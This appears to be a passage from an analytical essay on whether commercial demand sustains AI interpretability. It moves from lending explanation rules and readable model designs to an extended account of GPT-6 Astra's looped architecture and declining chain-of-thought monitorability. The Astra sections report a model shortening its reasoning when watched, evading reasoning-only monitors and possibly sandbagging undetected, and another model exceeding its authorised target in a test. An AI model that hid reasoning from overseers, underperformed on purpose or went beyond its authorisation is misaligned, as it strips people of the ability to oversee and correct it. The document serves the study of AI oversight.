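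The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, with effect from July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. None of the three main changes concerns the duty to give reasons, but one indirectly affects the demand for interpretability. It removes what NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* calls the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a policy that hurt a protected group even if nobody intended the harm. Lenders therefore have less reason to check their models for factors that stand in for race or sex.

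Bank supervisors have loosened their expectations too. The Federal Reserve's letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011 on how banks should test and document their models, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The text attached to the letter, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no enforceable standards, and banks that don't follow it will face no supervisory criticism. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). In *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, describes the regulators' job as giving banks the clarity and flexibility they need to innovate responsibly.

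The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The advocacy group Better Markets complains that this framework ignores the danger of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons, as NJTODAY.NEWS reports in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). States are also adding rules. Colorado's new rules extend to decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a customer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

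European law requires somewhat more. After a phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. The court held that a complicated formula would not be enough, but that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The EU's AI Act also classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and gives people a right to an explanation, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

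### The reasons for one refusal

Suppose a lender awards applicants points for each factor on a scorecard, approves anyone with at least 178, and rejects an applicant who gets 120. Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, the lender may choose which reasons to give for the rejection in several ways. For example, it may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants.

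| Invented scorecard | Applicant | Just passed | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card balances at 92% of limits | 15 | 40 | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Oldest account 14 months old | 20 | 32 | 12 | 52 | 32 |
| One late payment in two years | 30 | 45 | 15 | 48 | 18 |
| Eight months in current job | 10 | 20 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Income relative to debt payments | 45 | 43 | −2 | 47 | 2 |
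| Total | 120 | 180 | 60 | 216 | 96 |

Under the first method, the letter would cite high balances, then the late payment, then the short credit history, while the second method would put the short history first. The lender has to choose a comparison even when anyone can read the model, and that choice affects what the applicant learns.

The problem gets worse when factors interact. A more complex model might deduct 40 points only if an applicant has both high balances and a short history, and separately deduct 25 for the late payment. If the applicant misses the pass mark by 30 points, paying off the cards would recover all 40 and win approval, but a clean payment record would recover only 25 and leave the applicant 5 points short.

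Many explanation tools use Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. High balances do not change the score if they are added before the short history, and lower it by 40 points if they are added after it, so the tool assigns 20 points to each of the two. It assigns 25 to the late payment, so the letter lists that first. The calculation is correct, but the late payment on its own made no difference to the outcome. American law does not require the lender to disclose this, but an explanation of the kind the EU court suggested would.

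### Readable models or added explanations

Lenders have bought both kinds of product. The traditional credit scores sold by FICO are elaborate scorecards, which produce reasons almost as a by-product. Zest AI sells lenders machine-learning models together with software that works out how much each factor contributed. Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, took a middle course by constraining a neural network so that improving a factor could never lower an applicant's score. The constraint makes the reasons more sensible, and Equifax added it because lenders must give reasons, so it is a small example of legal demand changing a model's design.

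Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should not buy the second kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an added explanation cannot always match the original model, because if it did, the lender could make decisions with the explanation and discard the original. Suppose a simple approximation agrees with the model on 90% of decisions. For a lender that handles 200,000 applications, the explanation predicts a different decision from the model's in 20,000 of them, and applicants have no way of knowing whether theirs is one of those.

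Rudin also disputes that lenders need opaque models. She finds that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on tabular data, where each column is a meaningful variable. Her theoretical explanation is that when data are noisy, so many different models come close to the best possible accuracy that at least one of them is probably simple. Three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than 130 pieces of information.

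She tested the idea on lending in 2018, when FICO and several universities held a competition to build an opaque model of credit risk and then explain it. Her team submitted a readable model instead. It grouped the factors into ten small scores that people could inspect, then combined those scores into one. It was about as accurate as the opaque models the team tried, and FICO gave it an award.

One reply is that choosing a readable model that is only "about as accurate" as an opaque one can still cost a lender a lot of money. If a lender loses $50 million a year to defaults, an opaque model that reduced those losses by 2% would save it $1 million a year. The lender would keep that model unless a readable one saved at least as much by making compliance easier. Another reply, which the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton had made in 2016, is that simple kinds of model aren't always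 readable. A scorecard with hundreds of engineered factors may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

Some evidence also supports added explanations. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and FinRegLab, a non-profit organisation, tested explanation tools from seven companies on credit models. Some tools reliably identified the factors behind a refusal, even for complex models, but quality varied a good deal and no tool was best for every purpose. Rudin's logical point also applies to some explanations more than others. Shapley values can describe a model exactly, as in the example above, and still mislead because a short list of factors leaves out how they interact. A simple additive model avoids this problem because its factors don't interact.

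Lenders often lose almost nothing by using readable models, which make the legally required explanations easier to produce and check. The dependence and size conditions both have a good chance of holding. However, these models typically use a few dozen numbers about each applicant, which makes them very different from a frontier language model.

### Language models built to be read

Unlike a scorecard, whose inputs are already labeled, a language model has to form its own concepts from text, so a readable version needs some way to keep those concepts separate. hisku's *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* distinguishes between restricting the architecture so that tangled representations are hard or impossible to learn, and adding a penalty for them to the training score. Restrictions give stronger guarantees but may prevent the model from learning something useful, and the developer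 finds out how much only afterwards. Penalties are more flexible, but a model can satisfy them without becoming easier to understand, for example by having a neuron respond only to a single arbitrary fragment of text.

hisku's reason for expecting a cost is that superposition is efficient, so a network that cannot use it will know less for the same size. The hopeful answer is that the concepts most useful for prediction may largely be the ones people already use, in which case a readable model gives up little. hisku leaves the question open.

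Guide Labs, a start-up, has built a large model to test the hopeful answer. Its launch pitch, Y Combinator's *Guide Labs*, lists lending, medicine and drug discovery as fields where a model's answer must come with a reason. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, its chief executive, Adebayo (2024), writes that reverse-engineering finished models has produced plausible-looking explanations but no reliable control. In 2018, he and colleagues had already shown that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers produced much the same pictures even after they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers.

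Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a model with 8 billion parameters that represents text through about 33,000 concepts with labels from people's vocabulary, about 100,000 more that the model discovers for itself, and a remainder for whatever is left. The labels come from a system called Atlas, which, according to Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*, tags enormous datasets with concepts that people can understand. The score that the model gives to each possible next token is then a simple sum:

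score = Σ (strength of concept *k*) × (weight of concept *k* for this token) + remainder

In an invented example, the model scores "overdraft" as a possible next word. The concept of personal banking adds 2.1 to the score, debt adds 1.3, a formal tone subtracts 0.2, and the remainder adds 0.4, for a total of 3.6. An operator can lower the score to 2.3 by switching off "debt", without retraining the model. Guide Labs suggests that this kind of control could replace thousands of safety training examples. The model can also trace a passage back to the prompt and to its training data.

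In Guide Labs' tests, the concepts supplied more than 84% of the contribution to each token's score, so the model was not simply bypassing them. But the sum covers only the last step. It shows that "debt" made "overdraft" more likely, but not how the layers below identified debt as the subject of the text. That might be enough for a bank, but someone looking for a hidden aim would want to know what happened in those layers and whether the aim had a label at all.

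It is hard to measure how much this design reduces performance. Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This is encouraging, because a severely handicapped design would not get that close. However, the models also differ in other ways, and "within range" usually means somewhat behind. The best test would be to compare Steerling with an otherwise identical opaque model trained with the same data and computing power.

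Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability improved together when the company trained two types of language model across a thousandfold range of computing power. It presents this as evidence against the assumption that making a model interpretable reduces its capability. The result contradicts the fear that larger models necessarily become less interpretable. It does not by itself show that interpretable models are as capable as opaque ones, since opaque models also improve with scale. If an interpretable model rose from 50% to 60% on a test while an opaque one rose from 54% to 66%, the gap between them would have grown from 4 points to 6.

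Guide Labs is a small company. It raised $9 million in its first funding round, while Goodfire has raised $207 million in total. In June 2026, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform that runs on a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions. Clarity is an invitation-only research preview. It might eventually show what customers will pay for a readable model, but a preview of an 8-billion-parameter model cannot show whether they would choose it over a frontier model that gives better answers.

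### Models with mostly zero weights

OpenAI took a more radical approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then affect only a few others, so training favored keeping unrelated calculations separate.

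The team tested the result on simple tasks, deleting everything a model did not need for each one and leaving only the circuit that performs it. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes the two kinds. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end, where it determines the answer. People can follow every step of this circuit. Averaged over such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the team extracted from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

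Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. A model that would normally cost $1 million to train would therefore cost $100 million to $1 billion. Graphics chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so they gain little when the zeros are scattered. Better hardware or algorithms may reduce the extra computing power needed, and the team found that larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to read than smaller ones. But OpenAI built these models for research, and nobody could sell one in competition with ordinary models.

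| Readable design | What people can read | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scorecards and other simple credit models | The effect of every factor on the decision | Often little or no accuracy on tabular data |
| Steerling-8B | The concepts behind each token | Unclear; performance "within range" of models with 2 to 7 times the data |
| Sparse-weight transformers | Every step of some simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |

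Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to help interpret an existing dense one without replacing it. Connections translate each layer's activations between the two models, so that changing a readable feature in the sparse model has a corresponding effect in the dense one. The early results covered only small models and simple behaviours. If the method worked at scale, it would make an opaque model easier to study, and developers would have less reason to build a readable one.

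### The government as a customer

A government could pay for interpretability where private buyers won't. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that agencies and the military will hesitate to rely on systems they don't understand. It recommends that the US government fund basic interpretability research, favour interpretable AI when it buys, and sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations to find and repair weaknesses in systems used for national security. The funding could include prizes, tax credits and promises to be the first customer for interpretability platforms.

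Under the purchasing preference, an agency would put a dollar value on the risk of not understanding a system and add it to the price. If an opaque system were offered at $10 million and a readable one at $11 million, an agency that valued the opaque system's added risk at $2 million would buy the readable one. To do this fairly, the government needs a way to rank systems by how interpretable they are, which, according to the memo, is currently difficult and might be premature. Without a good ranking, agencies could reward whichever vendor produced the most convincing explanations.

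The government has taken up part of the first recommendation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and said the next national research plan should prioritise these subjects. Other organisations had asked for much the same, so the memo may not have influenced the plan, and Congress would still have to fund the work. For purchasing, however, the White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that agencies should ask sellers of language models for documents such as model cards. These describe a model's intended uses and test results, and a vendor can supply them even if the model is completely opaque.

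Even a generous federal preference for readable models might not affect the design of frontier models. Suppose federal agencies buy $1 billion a year from a developer with $50 billion in sales, and the preference is worth 20% of those orders, or $200 million. If a readable design reduced the developer's total sales by 1%, it would lose $500 million. The developer would do better to keep its main model opaque and either give up the preference or build a separate readable model for the government. A separate model could help the agencies that used it, but overseers mainly care about the developer's most capable model.

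### Small models and short letters

Lending meets the value condition better than most markets because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, and simple models let them do so at little cost. The demand has lasted for half a century and influenced the design of at least one neural network, but it depends on that low cost. If a lender wanted to replace its scorecard with a language model, a legal duty to list a few factors would not justify paying a hundred times more for computing to make the model interpretable, and would probably not justify accepting a noticeably worse model.

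Lenders' demand for explanations suits the oversight of frontier models even less. A refusal letter contains far less than an overseer would need to know about a frontier model, and the applicant cannot check whether the reasons are true. Because the CFPB is doing less to enforce the rules, a lender risks little by giving an explanation that is plausible but slightly wrong.

Lenders can also use frontier models without needing to explain how the models reach their outputs. A bank could have a language model read an applicant's payslips and bank statements, copy the income and debts into a form, and leave the decision to a scorecard. The rejection letter would give accurate reasons for the scorecard's decision. If the language model misread a payslip and entered too low an income, the letter would cite insufficient income, and the applicant could get the figure corrected without anyone finding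 out why the model got it wrong.

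## GPT-6 Astra and the move away from readable reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, The Information had reported that the model's design lets it do more of its reasoning inside its layers, without writing it down. Lenders keep simple models partly because they lose little by doing so. A frontier developer may have to give up performance to keep its model's reasoning readable, so Astra is a much harder test than lending of the argument that commercial demand will keep models transparent.

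### Why models write their reasoning down

A transformer makes one pass through its layers for each token, and during that pass information moves only upwards. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, but a result from the top layers can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the model reads on its next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that a transformer can do a great deal of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence unless it writes something down.

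As a simplification, suppose each layer of a model can do one step of a problem that takes 300 steps, each depending on the one before. A model with 60 layers needs five passes, so it has to write four intermediate results before the answer. If it could run its layers more than once before writing, it would have to write fewer intermediate results.

| Invented design | Steps before each written result | Intermediate results written |
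| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 layers, run once | 60 | 4 |
| 60 layers, run twice | 120 | 2 |
| 60 layers, run five times | 300 | 0 |

Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models much more capable. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits it with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the previous two years. Developers also got readable reasoning without having to train for it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote, so when later training rewards it for solving problems, it tends to reason in words that keep their usual meaning. But the later training rewards whatever text helps the model reach the answer, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think pretraining has so far had the stronger influence, and that much more reasoning training might change this.

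*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), published in July 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described readable reasoning as an opportunity that developers could easily lose. It asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing. It argued that the most serious harms would require sophisticated planning, and that long chains of reasoning had to pass through the written text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author. That December, OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers.

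Customers see little of this reasoning. Since its first reasoning model in 2024, OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users summaries instead of the raw text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body that OpenAI helped found, argues that withholding the raw text helps safety, because publishing it would put companies under pressure to make it look presentable and so make it a less accurate record.

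There is also a commercial reason. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the output, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats exact reasoning traces as something to protect and their theft as a safety issue too. A competitor could probably learn more from clearer reasoning. Customers therefore give developers little direct reason to keep raw reasoning readable, and its readability mostly benefits the developers' own monitoring and research teams.

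### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth, also called looping, lets a model think for longer before it writes. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a small research model that works in three stages. The first turns the input into a set of activations, *H*⁽⁰⁾. A block of layers then updates them again and again with the same weights:

*H*⁽ᵗ⁾ = *f*(*H*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, *eₜ*) for *t* = 1, 2, …, *T*

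Here *eₜ* encodes which repetition the block is on. After *T* repetitions, a final stage converts the activations into an answer. The operator can raise *T* after training to give the model more computation on a hard problem, without adding parameters or lengthening the text. Training scores only the final output, so the intermediate activations need not be understandable to a person.

The idea dates from 2018, but Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, were among the first to try it on a fairly large language model. They reported that extra repetitions dramatically improved their 3.5-billion-parameter model's performance on reasoning tasks. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the model could loop up to 50 times, using as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. A developer can therefore get better performance from a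 smaller model, which has fewer weights to store.

Each loop has to wait for the previous one, so a model that loops many times answers slowly. In standard implementations, each loop also stores its own record of earlier tokens, so memory use grows with the number of loops. *LoopCoder-v2* warns that too many loops make many of these designs impractical on devices with limited memory. The delay and memory use give developers a reason to limit looping even if they don't care about readability.

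A model that loops still writes tokens. Full latent reasoning replaces the written steps altogether, and a model might take a thousand latent steps before producing a word. Many safety researchers call this "neuralese". A model that loops two or three times is far from that, but it moves in the same direction, and the early argument about Astra was largely about how far OpenAI had gone.

### What OpenAI said about Astra

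The Information relied on an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He gathered from the report that Astra looped only a limited amount and still depended on written reasoning. He worried mainly about the next models, because OpenAI could scale up the technique until nearly all the reasoning was hidden. He had just helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, work that depended heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

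Pachocki responded in a post within hours, saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and that OpenAI referred questions back to his post. The figure reassured some critics, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Larsen had called the report very bad if true, but now thought the change in depth was minor and urged companies to go no further.

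The comparison with GPT-4 may understate the change. Redwood Research notes in a document on measuring depth that OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor.

Astra was a large improvement for customers. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle-solving and generalisation, where the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. Its lead was smaller on indexes that combine many kinds of task. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Nobody outside the company knows how much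 of the gain came from looping, so outsiders cannot calculate how much performance would be lost by keeping the model's reasoning readable.

### A less monitorable model

The evidence that Astra is harder to monitor comes from OpenAI itself. One measure is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its written reasoning should look like, such as avoiding a certain word. Low controllability helps overseers because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a sharp change.

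| Model | Followed instructions about its reasoning (texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra also shortened its reasoning disproportionately in some tests when it knew that a monitor was reading it, and it sometimes evaded monitors that saw only the reasoning. OpenAI thought it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly on a test. But monitors that also saw the model's actions still worked well. When researchers asked Astra to solve a hidden mathematics problem during another task, these monitors always detected it. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning inside unrelated text. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring.

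OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But such results are harder to interpret when a model is better at avoiding monitors. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

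Whether looping caused the decline is still in dispute. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 joint paper and then worked at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence, not architecture. Raschka found no evidence that looping was responsible and thinks stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna needed about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, but nobody concluded from this that Sol was less interpretable.

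Raschka's explanation works well for short reasoning, but it does not explain the jump in controllability, which OpenAI measured on texts of similar length, or why the presence of a monitor would shorten the reasoning. Looping isn't an obvious explanation for either, although a model that can plan more before it writes might also control its wording better.

| Statement | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
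| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source; OpenAI has not denied it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| It is harder to monitor than Sol | OpenAI's tests |
| Looping caused most of the decline | None published; Korbak and Raschka disagree |

OpenAI could settle the matter by training two models that differ only in whether they use looping, then comparing what they can do without written reasoning.

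### What OpenAI found in November

On 10 November, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), whose authors include Pachocki and Korbak. It examines four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models. The team used two proxies instead of trying to measure monitorability directly: controllability and how capable a model is when it cannot write any reasoning.

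Better pretraining let models do more without written reasoning. The team judged pretraining by perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, as H3's designers did. The result is to be expected, because ordinary text often gives the answer to a question without the working, so a model that predicts such text well has to get some answers right in a single pass. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post from December, collects evidence for the same correlation and asks all frontier developers to publish theirs.

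Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without words. This supports Greenblatt's general concern but is compatible with Korbak's view of Astra, because such changes can matter in principle even if OpenAI made little use of them. Reinforcement learning and model-written data, by contrast, could increase controllability. Korbak had found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

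The proxies measure what a model could hide, so a model can score high on either one and still reason openly. OpenAI calls them imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. If so, developers who refused every form of looping would still lose some readability. They could preserve more of it by no longer improving pretraining, but that would be a far greater sacrifice than giving up looping.

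### How much a model can do without writing

Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this ability in human working time in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a project at Redwood Research and other organisations. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. They then estimated how long people would need for the tasks that each model got right half the time.

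For GPT-5.5, the result was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% range: 167 to 691 days). If the trend continues, it will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. Most of the progress since GPT-4 has therefore depended on written reasoning, which is good for oversight.

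Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to work out a long-term plan to gain power or to collude with copies of itself. Their estimate is a lower bound, since a model might do better if trained for this format or learn to hide reasoning in harmless-looking text. The estimate covers what models could do unseen, not whether they do it.

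Astra may already be far above the trend. The system card includes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of about 30 minutes for mathematics, which Ward and colleagues' trend would not reach until after 2030. The estimate and the trend are not directly comparable, because the institute tested only one subject and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

### Measuring depth before training

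Tests like these require a finished model. To compare designs earlier, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations that a model can complete between readable steps. For example, if a model can add two numbers at a time, adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because it can form four sums at once, then two, then one.

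The calculated upper limit on depth for Google's open Gemma 3 models was 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. Developers have been able to scale up ordinary transformers without greatly extending the reasoning the models can do in one pass.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a standard for deciding what counts as a readable step. The model must output text, and the tokens must get their meaning from pretraining on human material. For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, *d* activations per layer and a text of *s* tokens, the depth is roughly

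*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *s* + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. Take a model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per layer and a text of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86.

| Design, using the invented model | Depth |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 5,160 |
| The same model on a text twice as long | 5,220 |
| All layers run twice | 10,320 |
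| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 5,160,000 |

For comparison, Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning deeper than 17,000. It estimates that ordinary scaling increases depth by a factor of 1.22 a year, so doubling the depth by looping equals about three and a half years of ordinary growth, and tripling it equals about five and a half. Astra's change could therefore be substantial, although latent reasoning could increase depth by a factor of a thousand.

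On this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, gets about 12,200 points of depth from a repeated balancing calculation. The calculation takes in only 16 numbers at a time and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could not support hidden reasoning. The measure also does not account for ordinary training, so a model whose written reasoning had turned into gibberish would keep the same score. It is most useful for noticing when a developer radically changes the architecture.

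### Disclosure and its limits

Outsiders had to argue about Astra on the basis of a leak and one sentence about GPT-4. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the release, asks companies to report the depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. An outside evaluator would verify the figures but might not need to see the architecture, because interviews with employees and a whistleblower channel could be enough.

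Redwood also wants companies to test whether models can learn to misbehave without revealing it in their reasoning, and to let outside experts review the results about every six months. It would be a warning sign if a new design improved a model's performance without written reasoning much more than its overall performance. Finally, companies would publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. Verified reports could reduce the danger Pachocki described, since a company would be less likely to abandon readable reasoning because it wrongly believed its rivals already had.

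The industry had already agreed on a weaker principle. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability provides similar insight. It suggested that they might turn down a slight gain in capability that made the reasoning much less legible. But each preference applied "all else equal", and its brief allowed other considerations to override it. All else is not equal when one design performs better, so the recommendation leaves a company free to do what OpenAI reportedly did.

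European rules go a little further. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice turns the joint paper's request to evaluate and report monitorability into a filing with the AI Office, which supervises the largest models. Signing the code is voluntary, and a filing does not by itself inform rivals or the public. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but Gizmodo notes that it did not define the limit. *Suspicious Minds*, by the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026), argues that gains in capability cannot come at the expense of the ability to scrutinise AI at all.

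A technical remedy may be easier for companies to accept. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model if its written reasoning is informative about its answer. They use mutual information, which for reasoning *C* and answer *Y* is

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose that someone who sees only the prompt thinks the model is equally likely to comply or refuse, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the reasoning makes one outcome 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and the reasoning has supplied 0.53.

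The method uses no monitor, so it avoids the direct pressure that led other models to leave cheating out of their reasoning. The team tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because researchers had trained the model against a monitor. All three became easier to monitor. The method also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. But reasoning can predict an answer without revealing why the model gave it. A model that wrote "I will approve this code" before approving it would score well even if it had detected that the code was faulty.

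### What readable reasoning would have to be worth

For about two years, written reasoning was the best way to make models more capable, so developers had a reason to use it even without commercial demand for interpretability. The delay between the first looped models and Astra is therefore weak evidence that commercial demand for readability held developers back. Slow answers, memory use and the success of written reasoning explain most of the delay.

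The dependence condition holds more clearly here than for probes, because a chain-of-thought monitor loses value when the model writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI has good reasons to want that monitor, since agents that attack other companies are bad for business and it believes the monitor would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in. This may be why OpenAI uses so little looping, if the reports are right. Pachocki says the company cares deeply about monitoring, but the extra computation that looping requires would also have given it a reason to limit looping.

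Size matters at each step. Suppose that every additional loop saves a developer less than the one before and does more damage to monitoring.

| Invented figures, in billions of dollars a year | Extra saving | Monitoring value lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First extra loop | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.3 | 1.2 |

This developer would add only one loop. It would add none if the monitoring that the first loop damages were worth two and a half times as much. A competitor that valued monitoring half as much would add a second loop and could then offer a cheaper model. Demand for monitoring can therefore limit how many loops a company adds without preventing looping altogether, and that limit changes whenever looping becomes cheaper.

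Substitutes for readable reasoning, such as probes, would also affect whether companies keep it. OpenAI says it is investigating monitors that read activations, and Goodfire's researchers now examine the internals of OpenAI's models. The Frontier Model Forum accepts in principle that such tools could replace written reasoning if they give as much insight. A company under competitive pressure might make the switch before they do.

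Readable reasoning could also become more valuable. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because the same small tendency to misbehave does more harm in a more capable model. Businesses that give agents access to their systems might then pay more for agents that a developer can reliably supervise. However, they would accept any method of supervision that seemed to work, not only one based on readable reasoning.

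If the November study is right about pretraining, the developer's choice is harder than it appears in the table. OpenAI would lose at most part of Astra's improvement by refusing to loop, but it might also have to forgo better base models to preserve today's monitorability. It seems very unlikely that any company would value monitoring that much while its competitors continue to improve their models. Bakker and Anwar's approach could help more than a larger market would, because it might reduce the performance lost by keeping reasoning readable instead of relying on customers to compensate developers for that loss. They tested it on research models, so its effect on the performance of a model like Astra is unknown.
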